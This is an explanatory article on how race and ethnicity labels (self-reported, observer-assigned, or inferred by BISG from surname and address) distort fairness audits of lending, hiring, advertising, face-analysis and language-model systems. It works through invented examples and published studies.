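Mortgage records also combine labels from different sources, but they identify the source of each label. US lenders ask applicants for their ethnicity and race. If someone applies in person and declines to answer, federal rules have required the lender to fill in the answers "on the basis of visual observation or surname". A loan officer could therefore record Tomás as Hispanic because of the name Valdés, even if he looked white to the officer. For Rima, the officer would have no Middle Eastern option and would probably choose white.

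Since 2018, lenders have had to report whether an applicant's race was self-identified or classified by a loan officer. An auditor of a loan-approval model can use that field to compare results for the two groups. Lenders don't guess race for online or telephone applications, so applicants who decline to answer have no race on file. Leaving them out of the audit is reasonable only if they resemble the applicants who answered, and people who expect discrimination may be more likely to decline.

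### The categories in New York's hiring audits

New York City requires certain audits of AI systems to use the employer categories. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, meaning the share of its members whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the rate for the most selected group:

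impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio. The law takes its groups from the EEO-1, so white means non-Hispanic white, Hispanic applicants of any race form one group, and MENA applicants count as white.

Suppose a tool selects half of 980 applicants of European descent but only 2 of 20 MENA applicants. The selection rate for the official white category, which includes both groups, is then (490 + 2) / 1,000 = 49.2%. The summary would not show that the tool selected MENA applicants at a fifth of the European rate. The lower combined rate would also make the treatment of other groups look slightly better. If the tool selects 40% of Black applicants, their impact ratio is 0.81 relative to the official white group and 0.80 relative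 to European applicants alone.

The law's single Hispanic group causes a different problem, because an audit would average results for people whom a tool may treat differently. If a video-interview tool penalises people for looking Hispanic, it may treat Tomás like any other white applicant and reject a darker-skinned Cuban American.

Adding a MENA category would only partly help. The city's rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and MENA applicants would often fall below that. The city also tells auditors not to use inferred race. This avoids inference errors but excludes applicants who don't state their race from the calculation. The published summary must give the number of these applicants.

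Local Law 144 refers to the categories that federal rules require employers to report, and those categories will no longer exist if the EEOC abolishes the report, as it has proposed. The city could keep the old list, but it might have to amend the law to do so. Colorado avoided this problem in its own reporting requirement, under which, according to Littler, employers must use the EEO-1 format as it stood on 1 March 2026.

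### Inferring race from a surname and an address

Many organisations have no race data at all. US law generally forbids lenders to ask about race outside mortgages, and social media companies often choose not to ask. Their auditors commonly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that health researchers published in 2009. It starts with a Census Bureau table that shows, for each common surname, how the people with that name answered the race and Hispanic questions. It then adjusts those percentages according to where the person lives:

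P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / sum of P(race | surname) × P(place | race) over all races

P(place | race) is the share of the country's people of that race who live in the person's neighbourhood. Auditors also get it from census counts. The formula assumes that people of the same race are equally likely to live in a given place, whatever their surname.

Here is the calculation for Rima Haddad, with invented figures. She lives in a neighbourhood with a large Hispanic population. The last two columns repeat the calculation with a surname table that has a MENA category.

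| Category | Share of Haddads, current table | Residents here per 100,000 of the group nationally | Result | Share of Haddads, table with MENA | Result with MENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88% | 1 | 74.6% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Hispanic | 5% | 4 | 16.9% | 5% | 7.3% |
| Black | 3% | 2 | 5.1% | 3% | 2.2% |
| All others | 4% | 1 | 3.4% | 4% | 1.5% |
| MENA | – | 3 | – | 78% | 85.4% |

For the first result, the weights are 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 for white, 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 for Hispanic, 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 for Black and 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 for all others. These add up to 1.18, so the estimated probability that Rima is white is 0.88 / 1.18 = 74.6%. Including the neighbourhood makes the estimate somewhat lower for white and higher for Hispanic, but white is still by far the most likely label.

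The current surname table follows the 1997 standard, so it classifies most people named Haddad as white. BISG therefore correctly predicts how Rima would appear in census statistics. A larger table or a more precise address wouldn't fix this category mismatch, because BISG has no MENA category to assign. Results are more mixed for surnames that MENA people share with other groups, such as Ahmed or Ali, because many people with these names report being Asian or Black.

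The assumption about surnames and places is also weak here because Arab Americans are much more concentrated in a few places, such as Dearborn, than white people in general. Someone named Haddad who lives in Dearborn is even more likely to be of Arab descent than a Haddad elsewhere, but under the current categories BISG uses the surname and location as evidence about whether the person is white.

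BISG has the opposite effect for Tomás. Based on his surname, it gives him a high probability of being Hispanic, which matches his own answer but not the impression of a stranger who sees only his photograph. It would probably classify a Hispanic woman as white if she took her husband's surname, Miller. When Airbnb studies discrimination against its guests, it instead has people judge race from a guest's name and photograph, which are close to what a host sees.

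### Inferred race in advertising audits

Mistakes in inferred race can hide discrimination from an audit. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) examined audits of the algorithms that decide which social media users see an ad. The auditor picks an audience with equal numbers of Black and white people and runs two ads at the same time, such as a job ad that might be delivered in a biased way and a neutral ad. If Black people make up a smaller share of those who see the job ad than of those who see the neutral one, the algorithm has treated the two ads differently. Running the ads together rules out other explanations, such as how many people from each group were online.

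The platform reports only totals, so the auditor needs to know the audience's race beforehand. A few states publish voter lists with race, and elsewhere auditors can use BISG. To test BISG, Imana and colleagues applied it to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose recorded race they knew, and assigned a voter to a race if BISG gave that race a probability above 50%. Of the people it classed as Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it classed as white, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups.

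This result is surprisingly bad even for BISG, because everyone classed as Black had a calculated probability above 50%, and some presumably far above, so clearly more than half of them should have been Black. The probabilities must have been too high for these voters, perhaps because people on a voter list differ from the residents the census counts. Black and white Americans also share many surnames, so BISG depends heavily on the address to tell them apart. The 47% is not a national figure, and Imana and colleagues advise auditors to measure the error rate again for every audience.

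They then simulated ad campaigns to test the effect of these errors. In one setting, the audience is 30,000 people and a fair ad reaches 6.5% of them. Suppose the algorithm shows the job ad to 5.7% of Black users and 7.3% of white users. With correct labels, Black people make up 43.5% of those who see the job ad and 50% of those who see the neutral one, a skew of 6.5 percentage points. With BISG labels and the North Carolina error rates, the study's formulas give 47.8% and 50%, a measured skew of only 2.2 points. A standard significance test would easily detect the 6.5-point skew but miss the 2.2-point one.

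Wrong labels can make a skew in ad delivery look smaller, because about half of the supposedly Black audience is not Black and sees the job ad at a higher rate than Black users do. Imana and colleagues found that, in an audience of 10,000, wrong labels could hide a skew in which Black users were up to about 40% less likely than white users to see the ad. Larger audiences made the skew easier to detect, as did a stricter cut-off for assigning race. Raising the required probability from 50% to 70% reduced the share of white people in the "Black" audience from 47% to 38%. But a stricter cut-off also excludes people whose names and addresses are typical of several groups, which makes the audience less representative and more expensive to assemble.

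Imana and colleagues proved that, in their model, wrong labels can shrink a real skew but never create a false one. This depends on their assumptions, especially that the algorithm responds to a person's true race and not to whatever led BISG to misclassify them. If white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods see fewer job ads than other white people, the errors could affect the measured skew differently. In other kinds of audit, label errors can make a disparity look smaller or larger. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race sometimes exaggerated disparities but was still useful for finding their direction. They also propose a correction based on known error rates, but they tested it only in simulations.

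After a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta began adjusting who sees ads for housing, jobs and credit. It measures the racial mix of the audience using BISG with a 50% cut-off. Imana and colleagues say it isn't clear whether Meta allows for the method's errors. If not, Meta could wrongly conclude that an ad reaches Black and white users about equally.

None of these figures measure how often white and MENA people are mislabeled as each other. If both the surname table and the voter list count Middle Eastern people as white, BISG's label for Rima would count as correct when checked against the voter list. An error rate measured this way covers only mistakes between the official categories, so a correction based on it can't recover a group that neither source records.

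### If the census stops asking

BISG uses census data on both surnames and neighbourhoods, so removing race questions from the 2030 census, as has been proposed, would force it to rely on old tables. Its errors would probably grow as people moved, married and immigrated, and the neighbourhood figures would go out of date fastest where the population was changing quickly.

Removing the questions would also end the most obvious chance to fix how BISG treats MENA people. If the 2030 census used the 2024 standard, which has a separate MENA box, the Bureau could publish a surname table in which most Haddads were no longer classified as white. Auditors could then find people like Rima in records with only a name and address. Without race questions, the newest full surname data would still come from a census that counted her as white.

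Voter lists and other government records could fill part of the gap. Researchers can build surname tables from voter lists, but only a few states publish lists with race, and those lists leave out noncitizens and unregistered citizens. Other government records cover more people, but some, such as the court files that Finlay and colleagues studied, seldom identify Hispanics as Hispanic. Adding such records to a surname table would make the table more likely to label people named Valdés as white, too.

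## How label errors change a measured disparity

Annotators, official records and surname formulas put some people in a different group from the one those people would choose. The effect on an audit depends on how many of these people are put in each group and whether the system treats them like the rest of the group they would choose.

### The formula for two groups

Suppose an audit compares groups 1 and 0, and the system makes errors on a share e1 of group 1 and a share e0 of group 0. Of the people labelled 1, a share p1 truly belong to group 1. Of the people labelled 0, a share p0 truly belong to group 0. "Truly" means according to the property under test, so p1 and p0 are undefined until the auditor chooses that property.

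The simplest assumption is that labelling errors are nondifferential, meaning that they are unrelated to the audited outcome among people of the same true group. A mislabelled member of group 1 is then as likely to suffer a system error as any other member of group 1. Each labelled group is a mixture:

rate for people labelled 1 = p1 × e1 + (1 − p1) × e0

rate for people labelled 0 = p0 × e0 + (1 − p0) × e1

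Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured disparity = (p1 + p0 − 1) × (e1 − e0) = (p1 + p0 − 1) × true disparity

With perfect labels, p1 and p0 are both 1 and the audit measures the true disparity. If labels are assigned by coin toss, both labelled groups contain the same mix of people, so p1 + p0 equals 1 and the measured disparity is zero. Labels between these extremes make the disparity look smaller than it is, which statisticians call attenuation. The sign changes only if the labels are worse than random, for example because someone swapped the two codes. If the true disparity is zero, the measured disparity is also zero, whatever the label errors.

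Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, derived an equivalent formula and noticed that, when two groups are the same size, errors split unevenly between them distort the disparity less than the same number split evenly. For example, suppose two groups of 100 people each have 40 wrong labels between them. If 20 people in each group have the wrong label, p1 and p0 are both 0.8 and the factor is 0.6. If all 40 come from group 1, everyone labelled 1 really belongs there, so p1 is 1, p0 is 100/140, and the factor rises to 0.71.

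### An invented bank

A bank has an automated check that wrongly rejects some new customers. An auditor samples 8,000 customers who identify as non-Hispanic white and 2,000 who identify as Hispanic. Annotators who see only the customers' photographs label 1% of the white customers Hispanic and 27% of the Hispanic customers white. The 27% figure is close to the share of Hispanics in Jones and colleagues' survey who said others usually saw them as white.

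| | Labelled white | Labelled Hispanic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify as non-Hispanic white | 7,920 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Identify as Hispanic | 540 | 1,460 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,460 | 1,540 | 10,000 |

Suppose first that the check uses only the application form. It wrongly rejects 4% of the white customers and 10% of the Hispanic customers, whatever they look like, so the true disparity is 6 points. Of the people labelled white, 7,920 / 8,460 = 93.6% identify as white, and of those labelled Hispanic, 1,460 / 1,540 = 94.8% identify as Hispanic. The factor is 0.936 + 0.948 − 1 = 0.884, so the audit measures a disparity of 6 × 0.884 = 5.3 points.

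The annotators missed more than a quarter of the Hispanic customers, but the measured disparity shrank by only about 12%, because the 540 people they missed are a small part of the group labelled white. With the same error rates in a city like Hialeah, where nine in ten residents are Hispanic, the attenuation factor would be 0.29, and the audit would measure a disparity of 1.7 points instead of 6. To work out the attenuation, an auditor therefore needs to know the sizes of the groups as well as the annotators' error rates.

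### When self-reports are the faulty labels

Now suppose the check uses only the photograph. It wrongly rejects 4% of customers who look white and 10% of those who look Hispanic, and the annotators' labels record correctly how each person looks. Those labels now match the property that causes the harm, so they show the full 6 points. The errors are in the self-reports, because 1% of the self-identified white group look Hispanic and 27% of the self-identified Hispanic group look white:

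self-identified white: 0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 10% = 4.06%

self-identified Hispanic: 0.73 × 10% + 0.27 × 4% = 8.38%

An audit that used self-reports would find a disparity of about 4.3 points. The formula gives the same answer, with a factor of 0.99 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.72.

The same 620 people have conflicting labels in both scenarios, including Tomás, the light-skinned Cuban American from the earlier example. The check that uses forms treats him like other Hispanic customers, while the check that uses photographs treats him like a white customer. The auditor can't determine which label is wrong by counting the disagreements, because that depends on how the system works and what the audit is for.

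Self-reports also understate the disparity by more in the second version (28%) than annotator labels do in the first (12%), because most of the people whose two labels differ are in the small self-identified Hispanic group.

### Correct labels in a bad category

The formula covers only people whose label is wrong under the audit's own definitions. If the definitions themselves are flawed, the audit can miss the harm even when every label is correct.

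Suppose that 2% of a "white" group are Middle Eastern or North African people like Rima, the Lebanese American from the same example. The photograph check wrongly rejects 10% of them and 4% of everyone else in the group. The rate for the whole group is

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 4% = 4.12%

The definition of white includes Rima, so nobody is mislabeled and the formula predicts no distortion. But the 4.12% rate doesn't show that the check wrongly rejects some of these customers two and a half times as often as the rest. In a group of 10,000 people, there would be 412 wrongful rejections instead of 400, and chance often moves such a count by 20. A larger sample would make the 4.12% estimate more precise but still wouldn't show the difference within the group.

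In a place like Dearborn, the category would also distort comparisons with other groups. If half of the white group were MENA, the group's rate would be 7%, and the disparity between it and a Hispanic group with a 10% rate would be 3 percentage points instead of 6.

### Errors related to the outcome

Label errors are differential when they are related to the outcome even among people of the same true group, and nondifferential otherwise. It is reasonable to assume that a clerk's typing mistakes are nondifferential. The assumption is much less plausible when the annotators and the audited system look at the same photographs, because whatever leads an annotator to choose the wrong group may also affect the system's decision.

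If the audit is about people who identify as Hispanic, perhaps because they are a legally protected group, the true disparity in the photograph check is 4.3 points, and the annotators' labels exaggerate it to 6. The check rejects Hispanic customers less often when the annotators label them white, so the people left in the labelled Hispanic group have a higher rejection rate than Hispanics as a whole.

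Differential error can also reverse a disparity. An identity check might compare a customer's photograph with their name and treat a Spanish surname on a white-looking face as a sign of fraud. If it wrongly rejects 26% of Hispanics who look white and 4% of everyone else, the rate is 9.9% for Hispanics and 4% for non-Hispanic white customers. But the annotators label the Hispanics who look white as white. With those labels, the rate is 5.4% for white customers and 4% for Hispanics, so the check seems to favour Hispanics.

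The next table compares these cases and adds one in which the disparity disappears. The true disparity is the one between self-identified groups. In every case, the photograph check wrongly rejects 4% of white customers, excluding the few it treats as Hispanic.

| What the check uses | Rejects Hispanics who look Hispanic | Rejects Hispanics who look white | True disparity | Disparity with annotator labels |
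|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 10% | 10% | 6.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Photograph only | 10% | 4% | 4.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Name and photograph, also slightly harsher on other Hispanics | 5.5% | 26% | 7.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Name and photograph | 4% | 26% | 5.9 points | −1.4 points |

The annotators' labels are identical in all four rows, but the disparity shrinks by 12% only in the first. An auditor who knew only how often the annotators were wrong would expect it to shrink by 12% in every row.

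Poor photographs can make an audit find a disparity where none exists. Suppose a tenth of the photographs in each group are badly lit, and a check wrongly rejects 22% of those customers and 2% of the others. The true rate of wrongful rejection is then 4% in both groups. If the 80 white customers whom the annotators label Hispanic all have badly lit photographs, while the errors about Hispanic customers are unrelated to lighting, the audit finds rates of 3.8% for customers labeled white and 4.9% for those labeled Hispanic. Differences in appearance may be the bigger problem in practice, since Khan and Fu's classifiers mostly disagreed about particular people rather than particular photographs. An AI annotator could make the problem worse if it learned from the same kind of images as the audited system and has the same weaknesses.

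### Early research on guessed labels

Much of the research on this problem began with lending. US regulators used BISG, the surname-and-address method, to support a $98 million fine against an auto lender, and later checks suggested that the method overstated disparities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues tried to explain why in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018).

Their simplest example has two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a disparity of 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone with the majority group of their neighbourhood gets 100% and 0%, a disparity of 100 points. In a second example, the lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood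 but still approves more people in the rich one. The true disparity is 10 points, but labelling people by neighbourhood gives 46.

Chen and colleagues tested how label errors change measured disparities, using about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded applicants' self-reported race. They estimated the probability that an applicant was of a given race from the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract, and assigned a label if the probability was above a threshold. These labels exaggerated the disparities in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. People labelled Black lived in heavily Black areas, where lenders approved Black applicants less often than elsewhere. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the exaggeration worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

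The researchers also tried skipping the labels and counting each application towards every group in proportion to the probability that the applicant belonged to it. This understated the disparities, whereas using the same probabilities to assign labels overstated them. Their method is cruder than BISG because they had no surnames.

Awasthi and colleagues found that guessing group membership more accurately doesn't always give a more accurate disparity. They compared how often a model that predicts high income correctly identified high earners among men and among women. The true difference was 0.115. When they guessed gender with seven classifiers, all between 82% and 85% accurate, they got differences from 0.10 to 0.20, and the least accurate classifier came closest to the true value. Six of the seven overestimated the difference. The attenuation formula rules this out for nondifferential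 errors, so the errors must have been differential. This is plausible because most of the classifiers used information such as occupation and marital status, which also helps to predict income.

In another test, the errors were close to nondifferential. Awasthi and colleagues guessed from footballers' names whether they were English or German, and audited a model that predicted wages from age and a skill rating. About a quarter of the nationality guesses were wrong. The measured disparity was off by 0.083 on average, a large error for a disparity of 0.14. They also proved that, even when the group labels come from the most accurate classifier possible, the measured disparity can be as large as possible when the true disparity is zero.

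Their paper also discusses work by Kallus, Mao and Zhou, who asked what an auditor can learn when outcomes and race are recorded only in separate datasets. Usually the auditor can find only a range of possible disparities. For example, in a neighbourhood with 50 white applicants, 50 Black applicants and 50 approvals, the lender may have approved all of the white applicants and none of the Black ones, or the reverse. The range can be too wide to be useful, but it accurately reflects what the data leave uncertain.

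*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) examines whether developers can build a fair model with unreliable group labels. The study compared 14 classifiers on four datasets while varying the errors in people's recorded sex. Four classifiers did consistently well, including one designed to tolerate label errors and one that used no group labels. This is encouraging for developers, but an auditor still needs good labels to check whether such a model is fair. The test also had only two groups, so it can't show what happens when a category is missing.

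Missing labels may distort an audit less than wrong labels do. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) hid some or all of the group labels that methods for reducing bias rely on, but kept them for measuring the results. Hiding the labels changed the recommended method in 37% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it in 54%.

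For the ad-delivery audits described earlier, Imana and colleagues assumed that Meta's algorithm responds to true race, which makes the errors nondifferential. Their reason is that the algorithm uses detailed profiles of user behaviour, which probably track race more closely than a surname and address do. That seems fair, but if the profiles also reflect where people live, the algorithm and BISG could still make related errors.

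### Three or more groups

With two groups, nondifferential errors can only make the groups look more alike. With three or more, they can push two groups apart, because people from a third group may join one of them. The rate for people with label j is then

measured rate for j = sum over all true groups k of (share of people labelled j who belong to k) × (true rate for k)

Suppose a system's error rate is 4% for white and Hispanic people and 10% for Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) people. Annotators mislabel 200 MENA people as Hispanic, which adds them to a group of 2,000 Hispanic people. The group labelled Hispanic then has 80 + 20 = 100 errors among 2,200 people, or about 4.5%. The audit finds a half-point disparity between white and Hispanic people, even though their error rates are the same, and it may not report the higher error rate for MENA people at all.

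The rule for choosing labels can itself cause errors. Auditors who infer race usually give each person the most likely category. If 100 people each have a 60% chance of being white and a 40% chance of being Black, this rule labels all of them white, so about 40 Black people are mislabeled even though every probability was right. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) showed that accurate probabilities alone don't prevent this problem. According to *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026), a commercial file of North Carolina voters undercounted Black voters by 28.2 points, and Dong and colleagues attributed 11.9 of those points to the rule.

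Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, separated the two kinds of error in real data. They matched about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose self-reported race was on file, with typical car insurance premiums for their age, gender and ZIP code. They then inferred each voter's race from first name, surname and address. To see what nondifferential errors would do, they replaced each premium with the average for the voter's self-reported group and compared the averages by inferred race. Finally, they compared the actual premiums by inferred race. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters:

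| | Self-reported race | Inferred race, nondifferential errors only | Inferred race, actual premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

The middle column shows attenuation. About 22% of the voters inferred to be Black were white, which lowered that group's average, and 11% of those inferred to be white were Black, which raised the white average. With the actual premiums, the Black disparity came out almost 30% too large instead of a third too small. The likely reason, as in Chen and colleagues' neighbourhood example, is that the method tends to assign people to the main group in their area, and premiums also depend on the area. Xin and colleagues found that errors were more common in ZIP codes with an unusual racial mix, and that the errors were still related to premiums after adjusting for that mix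 and for local income, poverty and unemployment.

These data probably make the effect look larger than it would be in most audits. The premiums were averages for a standard driver with a clean record, so two voters of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code always had the same premium. Location therefore accounted for an unusually large part of the differences in premiums, though real insurers also price by location. In the same dataset, the Hispanic and Asian disparities came out too small, so no single correction factor would have fixed all three disparities.

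Xin and colleagues also proved that nondifferential errors shrink the overall spread between groups if the errors are balanced, meaning that as many white people are labeled Black as Black people are labeled white. They describe their own data as comparatively balanced, which seems an overstatement, since about 140,000 Black voters were labeled white and 82,000 white voters were labeled Black. The errors in the invented bank are even less balanced, at 540 to 80.

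Kurbucz measured racial gaps in voter turnout among 464,700 people in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, guessing race from surnames alone. He compared people within the same precinct to keep differences between neighbourhoods from distorting the result. Assigning each person the most likely race for their surname shrank the Hispanic and Asian turnout gaps with white voters to 82% of their true size, and the Black gap to 53%. The Black gap was small, so it shrank less in absolute terms than the other two. Using the probabilities directly brought the Hispanic and Asian gaps close to their true size but made the estimate of the Black gap worse.

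Wrong labels can also make an audit's results look more certain than they are. In one of Kurbucz's simulations with four groups, the usual 95% confidence interval was 39% narrower when each person was given their most likely label than when the full probabilities were used, and the narrower interval contained the true value only 1% of the time. A confidence interval accounts for chance in who was sampled, but not for people placed in the wrong group. Collecting more data labeled the same way narrows the interval further but doesn't correct the error.

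### When the outcome label is wrong

An audit can have perfect group labels and still find a false disparity, because it also needs a record of what the right answer was. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, came across this while testing speech recognition from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in India. They recorded 112 rural and urban students, all of whom spoke English as a second language, and hired freelancers to write down what the students had said. They then counted how many words the software had changed, missed or added compared with the human transcript:

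word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the human transcript

The software seemed to do much worse for rural students because the transcribers, who came from cities, had corrected those students' grammar despite instructions not to. If a student said "he go to market" and the transcriber wrote "he goes to the market", software that got every word right would be scored with one substitution and one deletion in five words, an error rate of 40%. When the researchers corrected the transcripts against the recordings, the error rate fell only for rural students, and the disparity disappeared.

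This is differential error in the outcome label. The group labels, rural and urban, were not in doubt, but the transcribers made more mistakes about one group than the other. The study was small, and the researchers corrected the transcripts themselves, so an independent check would be useful. However, they had recordings that could establish what each student had said.

Outcome labels are harder to check when the record covers only some of the events. The COMPAS dispute is about predictions of reoffending, but the data show only who was arrested again. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked what would follow if white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but more often escaped arrest. For that to be true, an extra 12% of the white defendants must have reoffended without being caught. Under most assumptions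 about which defendants these were, the true disparities in COMPAS's errors would be larger than ProPublica reported. Other assumptions about the number of uncaught offenders would reverse some of the disparities, and arrest records alone can't show which assumption is right.

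## Which label fits which kind of harm

The right race label for an audit depends on how the harm would occur. A camera that underexposes dark skin, a landlord who dislikes an applicant's name and a hiring rule that favours certain postcodes can disadvantage the same person for different reasons. The table shows how an auditor should classify Rima, the Lebanese American from the earlier examples, and Tomás, the light-skinned Cuban American, in five kinds of audit.

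| Question | Property under test | Rima | Tomás |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does face software fail on darker skin? | Skin tone | Medium | Light |
| Does a résumé screener react to names? | The group a reader associates with the name | Middle Eastern | Hispanic |
| Do members of a protected group get fewer interviews? | Membership of the group | Arab | Hispanic |
| Does an image generator draw some groups as criminals? | The group viewers see | For a face like hers, it varies by viewer | For a face like his, white |
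| Does a medical model miss illness in some groups? | Depends on why it would | Several answers | Several answers |

The long-standing US form, which makes Rima white and not Hispanic, is little help in any row.

### Errors in face analysis

Many audits of face software use skin tone instead of race, largely because of one early study. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Those programs are now out of date, but the reasons for choosing skin type still apply.

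People in the same racial category can look very different, so a test on lighter-skinned Black faces shows little about how software handles darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also vary over time and between countries, and no census form covers both Senegal and Finland. Skin tone is also a plausible cause of errors, because default camera settings suit lighter skin and can leave darker faces poorly exposed. Buolamwini and Gebru still considered race labels suitable for other kinds of data, such as the records that programs use to predict reoffending.

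The sample in "Gender Shades" couldn't fully separate skin tone from other features. About 86% of the African politicians had darker skin and 97% of the European ones had lighter skin, so the darker- and lighter-skinned groups also differed in ancestry, and probably in hair and face shape. South Africa was the only country with a sizeable number of people in both groups.

Buolamwini and Gebru used the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types that dermatologists developed to judge how easily skin burns. A dermatologist decided the final type for each portrait. The researchers then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Three of the six types can apply to people whom others see as white, which leaves few for everyone else. Rima's olive skin would fall near the line between III and IV, so a small difference in judgement could move her from one group to the other.

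The newer Monk scale has ten tones and was designed for computer vision. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) used it to label Meta's set of 32,000 images because research had found the Fitzpatrick scale unreliable for labelling images. It collected several answers because lighting changes how skin looks in a photograph, annotators' own skin tone can affect their judgement, and people find it hard to label even their own skin. Three annotators each marked at least two neighbouring tones, and the dataset records how often they chose each one. Keeping all the answers shows where annotators disagreed, which a single winning label like FairFace's would hide.

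Lighting also makes it less clear what a skin-tone label records. A light-skinned man in shadow looks dark in the picture. An auditor testing whether software fails on dark images should label how he looks in the picture, but one testing whether it fails people with dark skin should label his actual skin tone, ideally measured in good light. An auditor who confuses the two may blame skin tone for errors that the shadow caused.

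Skin tone still affects how well recent systems work, as the 2025 tests on Sony's FHIBE photographs showed. But one face detector did worst on fair-skinned men with African ancestry, and an audit that grouped people by skin tone would have averaged their results with those of fair-skinned Europeans.

Skin tone is a poor label for false matches, which happen when software matches the faces of two different people. NIST's 2019 tests found many false matches among people born in East Asia and few among people born in Eastern Europe. Many Chinese and Polish people have similarly light skin, so an audit by skin tone would group them together. Ancestry or country of birth fits better. Self-defined ethnicity, which the British police tests of 2025 and 2026 used, is a reasonable substitute where it corresponds to ancestry.

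### Treatment triggered by a name

Researchers who test language models as recruiters often submit the same application many times and change only the name. The applicant is fictional, so she has no self-identified race. The test instead concerns the group that the model associates with her name.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated a 2004 experiment in which US employers called back applicants with White-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names. They tested 14 language models, with about 24,000 pairs of applications for each. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. The study included no Hispanic or Middle Eastern names.

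Researchers often choose names by looking up who has them. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) takes first names from lists based on voter and mortgage records and surnames from the census, and treats the resulting race labels only as shorthand for what a name signals. That caution is sensible because the audit depends on how a reader interprets a name, which can differ from the recorded race of the people who have it. A researcher using census tables could pick Haddad as a "white" surname, though in experiments by Maghbouleh and colleagues, common MENA names made people less likely to classify someone as white.

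Researchers therefore need to check how people and models read the names. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentFairBench* for a test of four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. Ten volunteers looked at the 30 names on their own, and every answer matched the intended group (White, Black or Hispanic). Four AI models also identified every group correctly. However, the researchers recruited this small panel themselves, and the names, such as Lakisha Washington and Jose Rodriguez, were easy to classify.

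The volunteers also inferred birthplace and social status from the names. They assumed that people with Hispanic names were born abroad in 95% of ratings, but never assumed this for the other names. They associated Black names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, and White names in none. Morla and colleagues therefore decline to interpret their results for Hispanic names as effects of race, because a model might be responding to presumed immigration. A name like Valdés gives the same impression of Tomás, who did immigrate, as of someone whose family has lived in New Mexico for three centuries.

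Across 7,909 decisions, Morla and colleagues found that White men's names scored lowest in the four hiring tests with a statistically reliable difference. The highest- and lowest-scoring groups were only 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reused some of these applications in 40,726 requests to five newer models. The study used ten names each for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, taken from a database of names tested on human readers. It compared each group with White applicants in hiring, lending and triage, using ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted Black-named applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White-named ones, with a margin of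 error from −0.5 to +0.2. The advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any difference between groups.

This is good evidence that these models react little to names in such tests. A model may treat Hispanic and White names alike because it doesn't discriminate, or because it didn't recognize the names as signs of ethnicity. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they didn't measure how the models interpreted the names. They also included no Middle Eastern names, so their results for the White group don't show how the models would treat Rima.

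*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) treats Arab or Middle Eastern, Hispanic, and White names as separate groups. Törnberg gave 19 models short biographies that differed only in the name and asked 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. All 19 models called people with Arab names hireable more often than people with White names, by an average of 7.6 points. But 16 models called people with Arab names warm less often, and 17 called them good communicators less often, both by an average of 2.4 points. An audit that counted Arab names as White would have missed these differences.

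The weak point is how Törnberg chose the names. The voter records he used have no Arab category, so he ranked names by how close an AI model placed them to phrases such as "Arab person". The resulting Arab list includes Rajesh, which is common in India, and Alain, which is French. If a few people had checked the list, they would probably have removed both. Without them, the measured effects could have been larger or smaller.

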